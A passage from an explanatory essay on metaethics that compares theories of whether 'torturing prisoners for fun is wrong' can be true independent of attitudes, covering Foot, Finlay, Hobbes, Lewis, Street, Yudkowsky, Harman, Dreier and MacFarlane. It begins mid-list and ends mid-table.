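2. Drawing nourishment plays a part in the life of an oak.
3. This oak's roots are too rotten to do it.
4. So this oak has bad roots.

Foot added the second step because not every typical feature matters. Hearts make a sound as they pump blood, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective. The kind of creature also matters, since lacking a sting is a defect in a worker bee but not in a wolf. These judgments do not depend on anyone's approval. According to Land's *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot (1920–2010)*, Foot thought that anyone who treats "good" as an expression of approval would have to explain some of them by asking which traits we would choose if we were such an organism, and she found this absurd.

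Foot held that moral judgments have the same form. Human beings act on reasons, so we can ask whether a person's will responds to reasons the way a human being's should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) describes vice, on this view, as a natural defect that we can blame a person for having. Bo's cruelty would be a defect in him, just as rotten roots are a defect in an oak.

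But Bo, unlike an oak, can ask why this should matter to him. Some natural defects do not matter to those who have them. Foot herself counts the inability to reproduce as a defect in a human being, though not the choice to remain childless. Yet an infertile person who never wanted children may be content. Why can't Bo be equally content with a defective will?

Foot replies that Bo's defect is in how he responds to reasons, whereas infertility is a defect of the body. She thinks the only standard of good practical reasoning for human beings is what human life requires, which includes taking other people's needs into account. On this view, if Bo says that the prisoners' pain gives him no reason to stop, he is reasoning badly, and he cannot demand a further reason to reason well. Foot here rejects her earlier view that moral demands give no reason to someone who lacks the relevant desires.

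The reply works only if the human form of life sets such a standard for reasoning. Levy (2009) argues that natural goodness may be a genuine kind of goodness without being a foundation for practical rationality. The content of the standard is also disputed. Millum thinks we should understand a trait's function as what natural selection favoured it for, and evolution is unlikely to have made humans as virtuous as possible. Foot denies that her claims about functions are claims about evolutionary history. She also denies that human good consists in survival and reproduction, pointing out that justice may require people to give up their lives.

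This avoids Millum's conclusion but makes the account less like botany. Lott (2018) defends Foot in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, and one of his examples shows the difficulty. Bull elk fight each other for mates, so part of the characteristic life of an elk consists in stopping other elk from living theirs. Lott believes that human life is not like this, but he concedes that the general framework of natural goodness does not prove it. Bo might claim that dominating the weak is part of human life in the same way. To answer him, Foot needs a view about which ways of living are good for human beings, and she cannot get it by counting how people actually live. Jordan accepts that Foot's standard does not come from what is typical in nature, but argues that this is not a fatal weakness. Even if this is right, the example of the oak supports Foot less than it first seemed to.

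### Finlay on ends and probabilities

Stephen Finlay completes "good" with an end, meaning any outcome that someone might aim at. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Confusion of Tongues*, a review of his book, explains that for him "good" means roughly having properties that make an end more probable, where the conversation makes clear which end is in question. For an act A and an end E, we can write this as:

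**A is good relative to E if and only if Pr(E given A) > Pr(E given not-A).**

If the inequality goes the other way, A is bad relative to E. Here are four cases with invented numbers:

| Act | End | Chance with the act | Chance without it | Relative to that end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred drinks hot lemonade | His throat feels better by evening | 0.6 | 0.4 | Good |
| Alfred drinks hot lemonade | He sleeps through the night | 0.5 | 0.7 | Bad |
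| Bo tortures a prisoner | The prisoner is healthy next month | 0.2 | 0.9 | Bad |
| Bo tortures a prisoner | Bo has an amusing afternoon | 0.8 | 0.3 | Good |

The lemonade and the torture are each good relative to one end and bad relative to another, without contradiction.

Finlay (2008), in *Oughts and ends*, treats "ought" similarly. He begins with predictions such as "the rain ought to stop by noon", which are about what is probable. Adding "in order that" turns a prediction into advice. Roughly, Alfred ought to do whatever is most likely to achieve the end. If a medicine he had not thought of would give his throat a 0.8 chance of feeling better, lemonade is still good relative to that end, but he ought to take the medicine. Finlay thinks moral "oughts" have the same meaning, and that speakers leave out "in order that" for rhetorical effect. In *Errors upon Errors* (2010), he suggests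 that this analysis covers advice that depends on a person's desires as well as demands that apply whatever the person wants, such as those of etiquette.

This seems to leave out the way "ought" recommends something. Finlay replies that people often recommend things with plain descriptions. Another review of his book, also titled *Confusion of Tongues* (2015), gives the example of telling someone who is kicking a photocopier, "To make it scan, you have to log in first." The speaker states a fact about the machine to tell the person to log in. Evers raises a different objection in *The End-Relational Theory of 'Ought' and the Weight of Reasons*. What we ought to do seems to be whatever the balance of reasons favours, and he argues that measuring the weight of reasons by probabilities, as Finlay's analysis suggests, does not explain why.

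### Does the choice of end bring the valuer back?

People's interests usually determine which end a conversation is about, but once the end is specified, the truth of the claim need not depend on anyone's attitudes. A coach's interest in basketball explains why we compare George with basketball players, but it does not change George's height. Likewise, once Ann makes clear that she means the prisoners' health, whether torture is bad relative to that end depends on what torture does to them, not on Bo's enjoyment or Ann's disapproval.

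The formula does not determine which ends deserve attention, so valuers become relevant again when we ask that question. It makes every uncertain end good relative to itself, since the probability of E given E is 1 and the probability of E given not-E is 0. Bo's amusement is good in this sense, just as the prisoners' health is. So Ann's claim can be true whatever Bo wants, but on Finlay's view it gives him a real reason only if he cares about the end. Moore wanted goodness to be what makes an end worth pursuing, and as Pigden points out, "good in order to achieve some end" cannot mean that.

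### "Evil" and the nuclear missile

Pigden's best counterexample to Geach is a nuclear missile. It may be an excellent missile, accurate and reliable, and many people would still call it evil. They seem to mean that it is evil without qualification, not that it is a bad missile, weapon or artefact, if we judge such things by how well they work.

Defenders of the other views have to say what completes the thought. Geach could say that building or firing the missile is an evil human act. Thomson and Kraut might say that the missile is bad for the people it threatens. Kraut explains cruelty in a similar way. He thinks a cruel person is bad because she aims at what is bad for others, and he is happy to call Hitler an absolutely bad person as long as we keep the word "person". Foot would look for a defect of will in those who would use the missile. For Finlay, the missile might be evil because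 it makes some end, such as the survival of a city, less likely. These are all sensible claims, but someone who calls the missile evil could accept any of them as a reason for the verdict without thinking it is what the verdict means.

Pigden also argues that Geach's test shows only that "good" is attributive in "good car", not that it is attributive everywhere. In that test, "this is a good car" fails to follow from "this is good" and "this is a car". People other than philosophers also use "good" predicatively. *1066 and All That*, a comic history of England from 1930, parodies the way history teachers really talked when it distinguishes Good Kings from Good Men, and both from Good Things, which may be people or Acts of Parliament.

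Geach worried that if "good" had both uses, it would be a pun, like "bank", and it would be a strange coincidence that other languages have the same pun. Pigden replies that one idea covers both uses. A good knife meets the requirements for knives, and a good thing meets the requirements for things. Often these are somebody's requirements, as when financiers call a counter-revolution a good thing. In Moore's use, they would have to come from the world itself rather than from anyone, so the world would have to demand that some things exist. Pigden thinks we can understand this idea perfectly well but that the world makes no such demands, so defending the meaning of "evil, period" against Geach does not show that anything is evil in that sense.

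## Good as what a valuer desires or endorses

Pigden thinks that when people call something a good thing, they often mean that it meets somebody's requirements. Thomas Hobbes had gone further and claimed that "good" and "evil" always refer back to a valuer, usually the person speaking. Anyone who accepts a view like this has to explain how a person could be wrong about what is good, and later versions of the view are mostly attempts to explain this.

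### Hobbes on desire and peace

Hobbes says in *Leviathan* (1651) that objects act on our senses and cause small motions inside us. A motion towards the object is a desire, and a motion away from it is an aversion. People call whatever they desire "good" and whatever they hate "evil". Hobbes says that these words are "ever used with relation to the person that useth them" and that nothing is "simply and absolutely so". His reason is that a person's body is always changing, so the same things do not always cause the same desires even in one person, and different people are much less likely to desire the same things.

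For Hobbes, people can still want things that are not good for them. He points out that people can seldom see to the end of an act's long chain of consequences, so something may only seem good. According to Gorham's *Hobbes and evil*, Hobbes thinks that drinking poison and starting a war are evil even for someone who wants to do them, because survival is the main good for everyone.

Hobbes also thinks that people with different desires can have a common rule of good and evil. On Gorham's reading, the argument goes roughly like this:

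1. Without a government, each person's appetites are the only measure of good and evil. People come into conflict, and everyone lives in fear of violence.
2. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, so nearly everyone has an interest in peace.
3. Some rules help to keep the peace. People should be grateful for gifts, for example, because otherwise nobody will help anyone. They should treat each other as equals, because nobody will make peace on worse terms.
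4. Reason can discover these rules, which Hobbes calls laws of nature, but people cannot rely on each other to follow them. So they agree to give power to a sovereign, who turns the rules into laws and punishes those who break them.

Whether gratitude helps to keep the peace does not depend on anyone's tastes. Hobbes thinks it can never be true that "war shall preserve life, and peace destroy it". So his common rule is relational but objective, like Finlay's claims about what makes an end more probable. In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, however, Hobbes writes as if the rule came from the sovereign, or from a judge whom the parties to a dispute have chosen, but Gorham thinks the sovereign's job is to apply and enforce the rules, not to invent them.

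Without a government, then, Ann speaks truly when she calls torture evil, and so does Bo when he calls it good. Under a government, Bo breaks the common rule. One of Hobbes's laws of nature allows punishment only for the sake of some future good, and torture for fun serves none. Ann can add that cruelty threatens a peace that Bo needs too. But this reply is weaker when the threat is smaller, and Bo may be quite safe if the prisoners have no friends and the guards are well armed.

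Hobbes might have answered that Bo could not exist. He thought that people are cruel because they feel secure and do not care what happens to others. He did not think anyone could enjoy other people's great suffering "without other end of his own".

### "I approve of it"

Without Hobbes's theory of government, the view is simply that when Ann says torture is wrong, she means that she disapproves of it. Suikkanen's *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism* explains why this is attractive. The view requires no facts beyond people's attitudes, and Ann can find out what is wrong by reflecting on her own. It also accounts for why people tend to do what they think is right, since thinking an act right is just thinking that they have a favourable attitude towards it.

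But the simple view makes Ann and Bo almost infallible. If they are sincere and know their own minds, what they say is true whenever they call something wrong. People do not treat their moral opinions this way. Someone who once approved of slavery and now condemns it will usually say that the earlier opinion was false. On the simple view it was true, because it correctly reported what the person felt at the time.

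Suikkanen describes two other problems for the simple view. The first is that it seems to give attitudes the wrong kind of power. If Ann came to approve of boiling babies alive, doing so would stop being wrong for her. The second, which comes from the philosopher James Dreier, is that the view explains motivation only when moral beliefs are true. If Ann mistakenly believes that she disapproves of eating meat, she lacks the attitude that was supposed to motivate her. Yet false moral beliefs seem to motivate people just as much as true ones do.

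On the simple view, Ann and Bo have each said something true about their own attitudes, so it is hard to see how they disagree.

### Lasting sentiments

Jesse Prinz, in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), bases wrongness on sentiments, which are lasting dispositions to have certain emotions, rather than on whatever a person feels at the moment. For example, someone with a sentiment against stealing tends to feel guilty after stealing and angry when others steal. Roughly, an act is wrong for a person who has such a sentiment against it. Suikkanen notes that subjectivists usually appeal to something more complex than simple approval, most often a moral standard that a person has internalised. Such a standard also consists partly of dispositions to feel blame, guilt and admiration.

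This allows people to be wrong in some cases. A tired or frightened person may feel nothing about an act that he is strongly disposed to condemn. Suppose Bo laughs with the other guards during the day and lies awake feeling guilty at night. When he says that torture is not wrong, he may be mistaken about his own sentiments, in which case his claim is false even relative to him.

If a theory looks only at the sentiments people actually have, then torture is not wrong for Bo as long as he sleeps well and would never feel guilty, even if he has never thought about what torture is like for the prisoners. Such a theory cannot correct for sentiments that rest on ignorance, which can last a lifetime.

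### What we would value if we could imagine it fully

In his 1989 symposium paper *Dispositional theories of value*, the philosopher David Lewis holds that a thing is a value exactly when people like us would tend to value it in ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who counts as "us".

On Lewis's account, to value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who wishes he didn't crave a drug desires it without valuing it. Conditions for valuing something are ideal when a person has full imaginative acquaintance with it, which means imagining as vividly and thoroughly as possible how things would be if it came about. Moore had used "what we desire to desire" as an example of a definition of "good" that leaves open whether the thing is good. Lewis replies that a definition can be correct without being obvious, so people can understand it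 and still wonder whether it is correct.

On this view, people can be badly wrong about value. Bo may enjoy torture only because he avoids thinking about it from the prisoner's side. If he imagined it fully, he might want to stop wanting it. If so, Ann is right and Bo is mistaken, even though he sincerely approves of torture and has never felt guilty.

But Bo might imagine everything and still be delighted. *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) describes this failure of people's responses to converge as a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's. Lewis's answer depends on who "we" are. He thinks that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which turn out to be true. The strongest is that all human beings are disposed to value it. Weaker claims cover fewer people, and the weakest covers only the speaker. If Bo is still delighted,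 Ann must replace her strongest claim with one about people like herself. That weaker claim may be true, but Bo can accept it and carry on as before.

Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, reports that Lewis called his view "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan also points out that the view leaves a gap, because Lewis did not believe that the right act is always the one that produces the most value. He seems to have thought, for example, that stealing could be wrong even if it did the most good for people in great need. So a theory of what is valuable does not yet explain what is forbidden, and Ann claims that torture is wrong, not just that a world without it would be better.

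In *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a paper from the same symposium, Michael Smith (1989) tries to prevent Ann's retreat. He thinks that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating in line with certain principles of reason. His example is a principle of limited altruism, which says that if a person could relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is desirable, other things being equal. On his view, if Bo knows that he could relieve the prisoners' pain and has no desire to, he is irrational in the same way as someone who doesn't want the means to his own ends, such as a person who badly wants to get home but has no desire to take the only train.

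Lewis objects that calling such a desire "rational" is just playing with words. He has a point, since everyone accepts that ignoring the means to one's ends is irrational, but Bo disputes that ignoring other people's pain is. Smith shows what form an answer to Bo could take, but he admits that principles like limited altruism may not be valid. If none are, he thinks, claims that acts are right are strictly speaking false, though we might then revise our idea of rightness and settle for a relativist version.

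### Street on what follows from a person's own values

Street's Darwinian dilemma was an argument against the existence of truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. In *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008), she proposes that a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that they have that reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Constructivists of this kind think that truths about reasons follow from what valuers already value, together with the non-moral facts, and do not exist before anyone values anything.

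Street thinks the standards for this scrutiny come from what it is to value something at all, not from outside. A man might say that he has overwhelming reason to be in Rome tonight, that flying is the only way to get there, and that he has no reason at all to fly. If he understands what he is saying, he does not really judge that he has reason to be in Rome, so this is not a case of someone choosing unusual values.

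This lets Ann argue with Bo without depending on his imagination or on what most people are like. She can look for something Bo cares about that counts against torture. Perhaps he thinks his own pain matters because of how it feels, or wants his children to become kind. If torture conflicts with values he holds more deeply, he has reason to stop, whether or not he realises it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has made no mistake about the facts or in logic, and none of his other values count against his aim. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people.

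Street tries to make this easier to accept by asking what such a person would be like. Her essay's title comes from Parfit's case of a man who cares about his pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on another day. He might start caring about the agony as soon as Tuesday arrives. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, agrees with her that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make the Tuesday self suffer. His life would therefore be much stranger than the short description of the case suggests.

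Street thinks the same is true of Caligula. Cruel people in real life usually have other values, such as friendship or a wish for respect, that give them reasons to change. Someone without any such values would be more like an alien than a human being, and Street finds it less surprising that such a creature has no reason to care about what we care about. We would still have all our reasons to stop him, because those depend on our values, not his. To insist that he has a reason to stop anyway, we would need the independent truths that her Darwinian argument was meant to rule out.

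This is persuasive about Caligula, but Bo can be more ordinary. He might love his family, keep his promises to the other guards and think that the prisoners' suffering does not matter. These values are ugly, but they need not conflict, and many people in history have had values like them. Ann could show that Bo has a reason to stop only if his concern for his family rests on something that he must also recognise in the prisoners. It often might, but Street's theory does not guarantee it, so whether Bo is mistaken depends on the details of his values.

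### A fixed standard

On the views of Prinz, Lewis and Street, a big enough change in Ann's attitudes could make torture right for her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, tried to avoid this conclusion in a series of posts in 2008. Readers of LessWrong, the web forum he founded, argued about the posts for years.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky imagines that someone slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He thinks that killing would still be wrong. A relativist might think that "wrong" means "violates whatever standard the speaker has at the time", so if the pill changes the speaker's standard, it can change what is wrong for him. Yudkowsky thinks that "wrong" always refers to one particular standard. The pill gives him a new standard, but it does not change whether killing violates the one that "wrong" refers to.

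The standard s₀ is the one that human valuing picked out. It includes questions such as whether anyone died, whether people are happy and control their own lives, and whether the outcome is just. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them. Yudkowsky thinks it is far too large to write down, and that people use it without being able to see all of it. So people can be wrong about what is right, as slave owners were.

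Yudkowsky compares rightness with a remainder in arithmetic. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of 2 when we divide them into fives. A creature whose brain worked this out automatically might mistake the remainder for an extra physical property, like electric charge, but the group really would have a remainder of 2. Similarly, he thinks there are facts about which acts are right, even though rightness is not an extra ingredient in the world.

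He distinguishes all this from personal preference. In the comments on *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he discusses someone who chooses ice cream with walnuts because he likes them better than almonds. If that person's tastes changed, choosing almonds would be fine. But the justification for saving a child is that the child will live, and a change in the rescuer's tastes does not affect that.

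The word "water" works in a similar way. English speakers determined what "water" refers to by using it for the liquid in rivers and lakes, which turned out to be H2O. But "water contains hydrogen" is not a claim about English speakers, and it would still be true if they all used the word for something else. If people on another planet use the same sound for a different liquid, they do not disagree with us about water. Similarly, human values may explain why "right" refers to s₀ without being part of what anyone says when they call an act right.

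This also suggests a reply to Moore. On Yudkowsky's view, asking why happiness is good is a bit like asking why 4 equals 4, because happiness is already part of what "good" stands for. The question seems open because nobody can see everything the word stands for at once.

### Is this relativism under another name?

Yudkowsky describes his view as "real and objective, just not universal". This is fair in one respect, because if he is right, Ann's sentence is complete as it stands and nobody's attitudes make it true. A relativist might say that torture would be right if we all came to love it, but Yudkowsky denies this.

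But his view does not give realists everything they want. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks no moral argument would move it, because no argument could move every possible mind. One commenter pointed out that somebody could give this mind the same speech Yudkowsky gives to humans. In that version, "good" would mean having more paperclips, and the mind would have no reason to care about children. Yudkowsky can say that only his standard is right, but he would be using that standard to judge.

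Lewis had already considered a similar way of fixing what "value" refers to. He imagined that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. We could insist that the word refers to what we are actually disposed to value, so that these things would not have been values even then. Lewis thought that this makes the worry that our values are arbitrary harder to express but does not remove it. He seems to be right, because someone with that worry wants to know whether our standard is special, and learning that we have named it "right" does not answer that question.

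The infallibility problem also returns in a milder form. Ann can be wrong about particular acts and about what her deepest standard implies. But if "right" just names that standard, she can be sure without investigation that the standard as a whole is right. Yet people seem able to wonder whether even their deepest values are mistaken.

The comparison with water is also limited. Samples from rivers and lakes share a chemical structure whatever we think of them, but survival, happiness, freedom and justice may have nothing in common except that human beings care about them. If so, our attitudes play a larger part in grouping these things under one standard than in grouping those samples as water.

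There may also be more than one human standard. A commenter, Roko, objected that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person. If each person's word refers to a different standard, the truth of "torture is wrong" can vary with the speaker after all. Another commenter, Richard, added that two people arguing about abortion would then be talking about different things. Yudkowsky's answer is a psychological claim that could be false. He says human minds are much alike, so many moral disputes might disappear if people knew all the facts and had a very long time to think.

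If Yudkowsky is right about psychology and Bo is an ordinary human being, Bo is mistaken. Torture violates the standard that his own word "wrong" refers to, however much he enjoys it, and it would still be wrong if everyone took the pill. If Bo's deepest standard is different, his "wrong" refers to something else. Ann's claim is then still true, and Bo's claim is also true in his own language. This is close to what Dogramaci concluded about a Bo from a community with radically different values, although Dogramaci considers himself a realist.

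## Truth relative to a moral framework or a speaker

Yudkowsky hoped that nearly all humans share one deep standard. Suppose they do not, and Ann and Bo judge by fundamentally different standards. Relativists think that Ann and Bo can then both be right about torture, each relative to a standard. Relativists disagree among themselves about whose standard is relevant and how it affects the truth of a claim.

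### Harman on inner judgments

Harman's best-known argument is in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975; Spanish translation, *Una defensa del relativismo moral*, Harman 2015). He thinks morality arises when the members of a group implicitly agree on how to treat each other. Each member needs only to intend to follow certain principles, on the understanding that the others intend the same. Orchestra players have a similar understanding, though they might struggle to state it.

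Lomasky (1979), in *Harman's Moral Relativism*, quotes Harman calling his view "a soberly logical thesis". The thesis concerns the form of inner judgments, Harman's term for judgments that someone ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of that person to do it. "He is evil" and "that institution is unjust" are not inner judgments, and Harman does not claim that they are relative. He also leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others.

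Harman's main example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who grew up honouring the "family" and despising everyone else. He is assigned to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt. If we told him that he ought not to, he would laugh. Only practical difficulties, such as the risk of getting caught, would give him any reason to hold back. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that killing Ortcutt would be wrong *of him*. We can still call him a criminal and send the police after him. We can also say that the killing is wrong, because that is a judgment about the killing and does not imply that he has a reason to refrain.

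Harman also thinks it sounds too weak to say that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews. His explanation is that Hitler seems to have been beyond the reach of the moral considerations we have in mind, not that "wrong" is too mild a word for so enormous a crime. To support this, he imagines an admirer of Stalin who believes that Stalin dreaded killing millions but went ahead in anguish because he thought the alternative was worse. Someone who accepted this story could say without oddness that it was still wrong of Stalin, even though he also killed millions.

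Applied to Bo, the argument goes like this:

1. If Ann says that Bo morally ought not to torture prisoners, she implies that Bo has reasons not to, and she endorses those reasons.
2. A person's reasons come from his or her goals, desires or intentions. Being rational is not enough to supply them.
3. So Ann is assuming that Bo shares certain motivating attitudes with her and her listeners.
4. These attitudes are intentions to keep to an implicit agreement.
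5. So her judgment makes sense only in relation to that agreement, and she can properly make it only about someone who is party to it.

Harman writes the moral "ought" as a four-place relation, Ought(A, D, C, M). It means roughly that, given agent A's motivating attitudes M and certain considerations C, the best reasons for A support act D. Everyone accepts the relativity to considerations. Considering that you promised, you ought to attend the council meeting, but considering that you are the only living relative, you ought to go to the funeral. Harman is a relativist because he also makes "ought" relative to M. Speakers usually leave M unstated because they share it with the agent and the audience. But a spy might use "ought" in relation to attitudes he does not share, telling the friend who has unmasked him, "As a citizen you ought to turn me in, but I hope you won't."

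Harman assumes step 2, which is close to Bernard Williams's view that all reasons are internal, and says he will defend it elsewhere. The examples support it less than they may seem to, because a remark can be odd without being false. If every prisoner in a jail died, "some of the prisoners died" would be an odd thing to say, but true. Similarly, "It was wrong of him" may suggest a lapse by someone who could have listened to us, yet be true even when that suggestion is false.

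In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman reports that he has also tried such a case on his students. Invulnerable Martians land on Earth. They do not care about human beings and have no reason at all to refrain from harming us. Harman asks whether it is wrong of them to harm us. Some students say no. Others say yes, then withdraw the answer when he reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. But some reply that they took him to mean no reason of self-interest, and that they don't see how the Martians could lack a moral reason. Nagel would agree with these students, so the example will persuade only people who already accept something like step 2.

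The 1975 argument covers "Bo ought not to torture prisoners," but not Ann's original sentence, "Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong," because that is a judgment about a kind of act. If Bo is like the contented employee, Ann cannot properly say that he ought not to torture prisoners, but she can call him evil. On Harman's 1975 view, therefore, "evil" may be less relative than "ought".

### Why harming seems worse than not helping

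Harman offers step 4 as a hypothesis and supports it with a common moral judgment that he thinks is otherwise hard to explain. Most people think a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though the doctor has a duty to help as many patients as possible. They treat the duty not to harm as stricter than the duty to help. This would be puzzling if morality came only from sympathy, since there are five people to sympathise with on one side and one on the other.

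Harman uses bargaining to explain why our morality treats the duty not to harm others as stronger than the duty to help them. Rich and poor, strong and weak all gain if everyone avoids harming everyone else, so they can all accept a strict rule against harm. The rich and strong would resist an equally strict rule of mutual aid, because they would give most of the help and get little back. The likely compromise is a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help. Harman says he is only explaining this feature of our morality, not approving of it.

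A simpler rival explanation is that a person can avoid harming anyone but cannot help everyone, so even people with equal wealth and power might settle on a limited duty to help. Harman also needs to explain why we have duties to those who cannot bargain. He admits that our opposition to cruelty to animals comes from a wish for coherence rather than an agreement with animals, because it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to people but not to animals. He adds that coherence is not an irresistible force, and that this is why our attitudes to animals are weak and wavering. This leaves Bo's prisoners with weak protection. They are locked up and have nothing to offer, so if the guards have an agreement only among themselves, the prisoners must rely mainly on the guards' dislike of arbitrary distinctions.

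### Three relativisms and a formula

In 1978 Harman distinguished three kinds of moral relativism:

- **Normative moral relativism:** people can be subject to different moral demands at the deepest level, as in Harman's four conditions for Ann and Bo.
- **Moral judgment relativism:** moral judgments contain an unstated reference to a person, a group or a set of moral demands.
- **Meta-ethical relativism:** two moral judgments about the same case can really conflict and both be right.

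Someone can hold one of these views without the others. An existentialist might think that people are subject only to the principles they accept. At most one of two conflicting judgments about Bo would then be right, depending on Bo's principles. An emotivist, who thinks moral claims express feelings, might accept that conflicting judgments can both be right and still apply the same principles to everyone.

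Harman derives normative moral relativism from two assumptions. The first is that a moral demand applies to people only if they accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance, poor reasoning or some other non-moral defect. The second is that some people with no such defect reject a demand that applies to others. Harman's examples include professional criminals with no qualms about killing for gain, and the Hopi, who, according to the philosopher Richard Brandt, did not accept as strong a demand against cruelty to animals as middle-class Americans did.

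One might object that if a demand applies to Ann and not to Bo, a deeper moral principle covering them both must explain why. Harman replies that the principle need not be moral. In his view, the demand applies to Ann because it is rational for her to accept it. Bo starts from different commitments, so it is not rational for him to accept it. This is a good reply if the first assumption is true, but that assumption repeats the 1975 claim about reasons, which realists reject.

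Harman also rejects the principle, which many people take for granted, that if it would be wrong of him to do something, it would be wrong of anyone in a similar situation. His reason is that others may not share his morality. He does accept that if it would be wrong of someone else, it would also be wrong of him, because he makes such judgments only about people who share the relevant part of his morality.

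In *Moral Relativism and Moral Objectivity* (1996), a book with Judith Jarvis Thomson, Harman gives a more general formula. The philosopher Stephen Stich quotes it in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*. For the purpose of assigning truth conditions, Harman treats the first of these sentences as short for the second:

**It would be morally wrong of P to do D.**

**In relation to moral framework M, it would be morally wrong of P to do D.**

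Most people do not intend their moral claims to be relative. Harman thinks we should usually still count these claims as true if they are true relative to the speaker's framework, just as we count "the train is moving" as true even when the speaker doesn't realise that motion is relative.

Stich finds this hard to assess, because Harman has not said what assigning truth conditions is for or what makes one assignment better than another. He is also puzzled by Harman's claim that no moral framework is true. Suppose Ann's framework includes the claim that torture is wrong. On some theories of truth, calling a claim true adds nothing to asserting it, so if Ann accepts the claim, she must also call it true. She then cannot agree that no part of her framework is true.

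Harman replies that this rule about truth fails for relative claims. If Jack says "I am sick", the truth of his remark depends on whether Jack is sick, not on whether Harman is. Harman is right about "I", but his reply helps only if "wrong" works the same way.

### Dreier's speaker relativism

In *Internalism and speaker relativism* (1990), James Dreier argues that speaker relativism best explains internalism, the thesis that nobody can accept a moral judgment without having a motivating reason. For example, if Ann sincerely thinks that torture is wrong, she must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Dreier takes this connection to be logical and not just a fact about human psychology, so a theory of what it is to accept a moral claim should explain it.

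Dreier borrows his account of meaning from David Kaplan's work on indexicals, words such as "I" and "yesterday". "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, and Kaplan calls this fixed rule the word's character. Its content, which is what people assert with it, changes from speaker to speaker. On Dreier's view, "wrong" also has a fixed rule, which is that it picks out whatever property the speaker's moral system condemns. A moral system is roughly a person's moral outlook, perhaps revised in light of better information and reflection.

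Suppose Ann's system condemns exactly the acts that cause suffering without preventing anything worse, and Bo's condemns exactly the acts that betray a fellow guard. When Ann says torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, she asserts that it causes suffering without preventing anything worse. When Bo says it is not wrong, he asserts that it does not betray a fellow guard. Both assertions are true, and neither is about anyone's attitudes, although Ann's attitudes determine which property she means by "wrong".

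This also explains how false moral beliefs can motivate people, which the simple view could not explain. On Dreier's view, Ann might believe that vaccinating children is wrong because she thinks the needle hurts them and the vaccine does nothing. Her belief is false, because the vaccine prevents disease, but it can still motivate her because she is against causing pointless suffering.

Suikkanen explains that speaker relativism also makes morality less dependent on people's attitudes. If Ann asks herself whether torture would be fine if she came to love it, the answer is no, because torture would still cause pointless suffering, and that is the property her word "wrong" refers to now. But if she actually came to love torture, her word "wrong" would refer to a different property, and she could then truly say that torture was not wrong.

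The argument from motivation relies on a connection between moral judgment and motivation, but someone who is deeply depressed may judge that he ought to visit his mother and feel no pull to do it. *Contextualism in Ethics* therefore describes the connection as intrinsic but defeasible, meaning that it can fail in some circumstances. Rival theories can explain a weaker connection more easily, perhaps just by pointing out that most people care about morality. Dreier (2009) says in *Relativism (and Expressivism) and the Problem of Disagreement* that expressivists can explain the connection too, since they think that someone who makes a moral judgment is expressing a motivating state. So even if the argument counts against realism, it does not support relativism over expressivism.

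### Ten miners

Later contextualists developed Dreier's idea using the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "must" and "ought", in which the context supplies a set of possible outcomes and a standard for ranking them. "We must not eat meat" is then true if nobody eats meat in any of the highest-ranked outcomes.

Suikkanen discusses a problem that Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane raised for this account. Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and we do not know which. Water is rising, and we have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If we block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, and if we block the other, all ten die. If we block neither, the water divides between the shafts and only the lowest miner drowns.

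Blocking neither shaft seems right. It saves nine people for certain, whereas blocking one saves five on average if they are equally likely to be in either shaft. But all ten live in the best outcomes, and in all of those we have blocked a shaft, so the simple Kratzer account wrongly implies that we ought to block one. Contextualists can repair the account by ranking the available acts by their expected results instead of ranking outcomes.

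A harder case is an adviser who knows where the miners are and says, "No, you ought to block A." If each person's "ought" depends on that person's own information, the adviser is answering a different question from ours. Kolodny and MacFarlane think that she is answering our question, and that she can correctly call our conclusion false even though it was the right one to draw from what we knew.

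### Truth that depends on who is assessing

MacFarlane has developed this idea into a general theory. In *Making Sense of Relative Truth* (MacFarlane 2005), he calls a claim assessment-sensitive if its truth value can vary with the context in which someone assesses it, not only the context in which someone makes it. Truth relativists think moral claims such as Ann's are assessment-sensitive.

Philosophers already accept that a claim's truth can vary between possible worlds. As Dreier explains, the same claim, that the Earth has exactly one moon, is true in our world and false in a possible world where it has two. Many also think that a claim such as "the United States has never had a black president" was true in 1810 and is false now. Truth relativists hold that a claim's truth can also vary with moral standards.

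The truth conditions of Ann's sentence on the two views are as follows:

According to Dreier, when Ann says "Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong", her statement is true if and only if torturing prisoners for fun has the property that her moral system condemns.

According to MacFarlane, Ann's statement "Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong" is true as assessed by X if and only if X's moral standards forbid torturing prisoners for fun.

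If Ann's standards forbid torture for fun and Bo's permit it, we get these results:

| What someone says | Who assesses it | Dreier | MacFarlane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: "It is wrong." | Ann | True | True |
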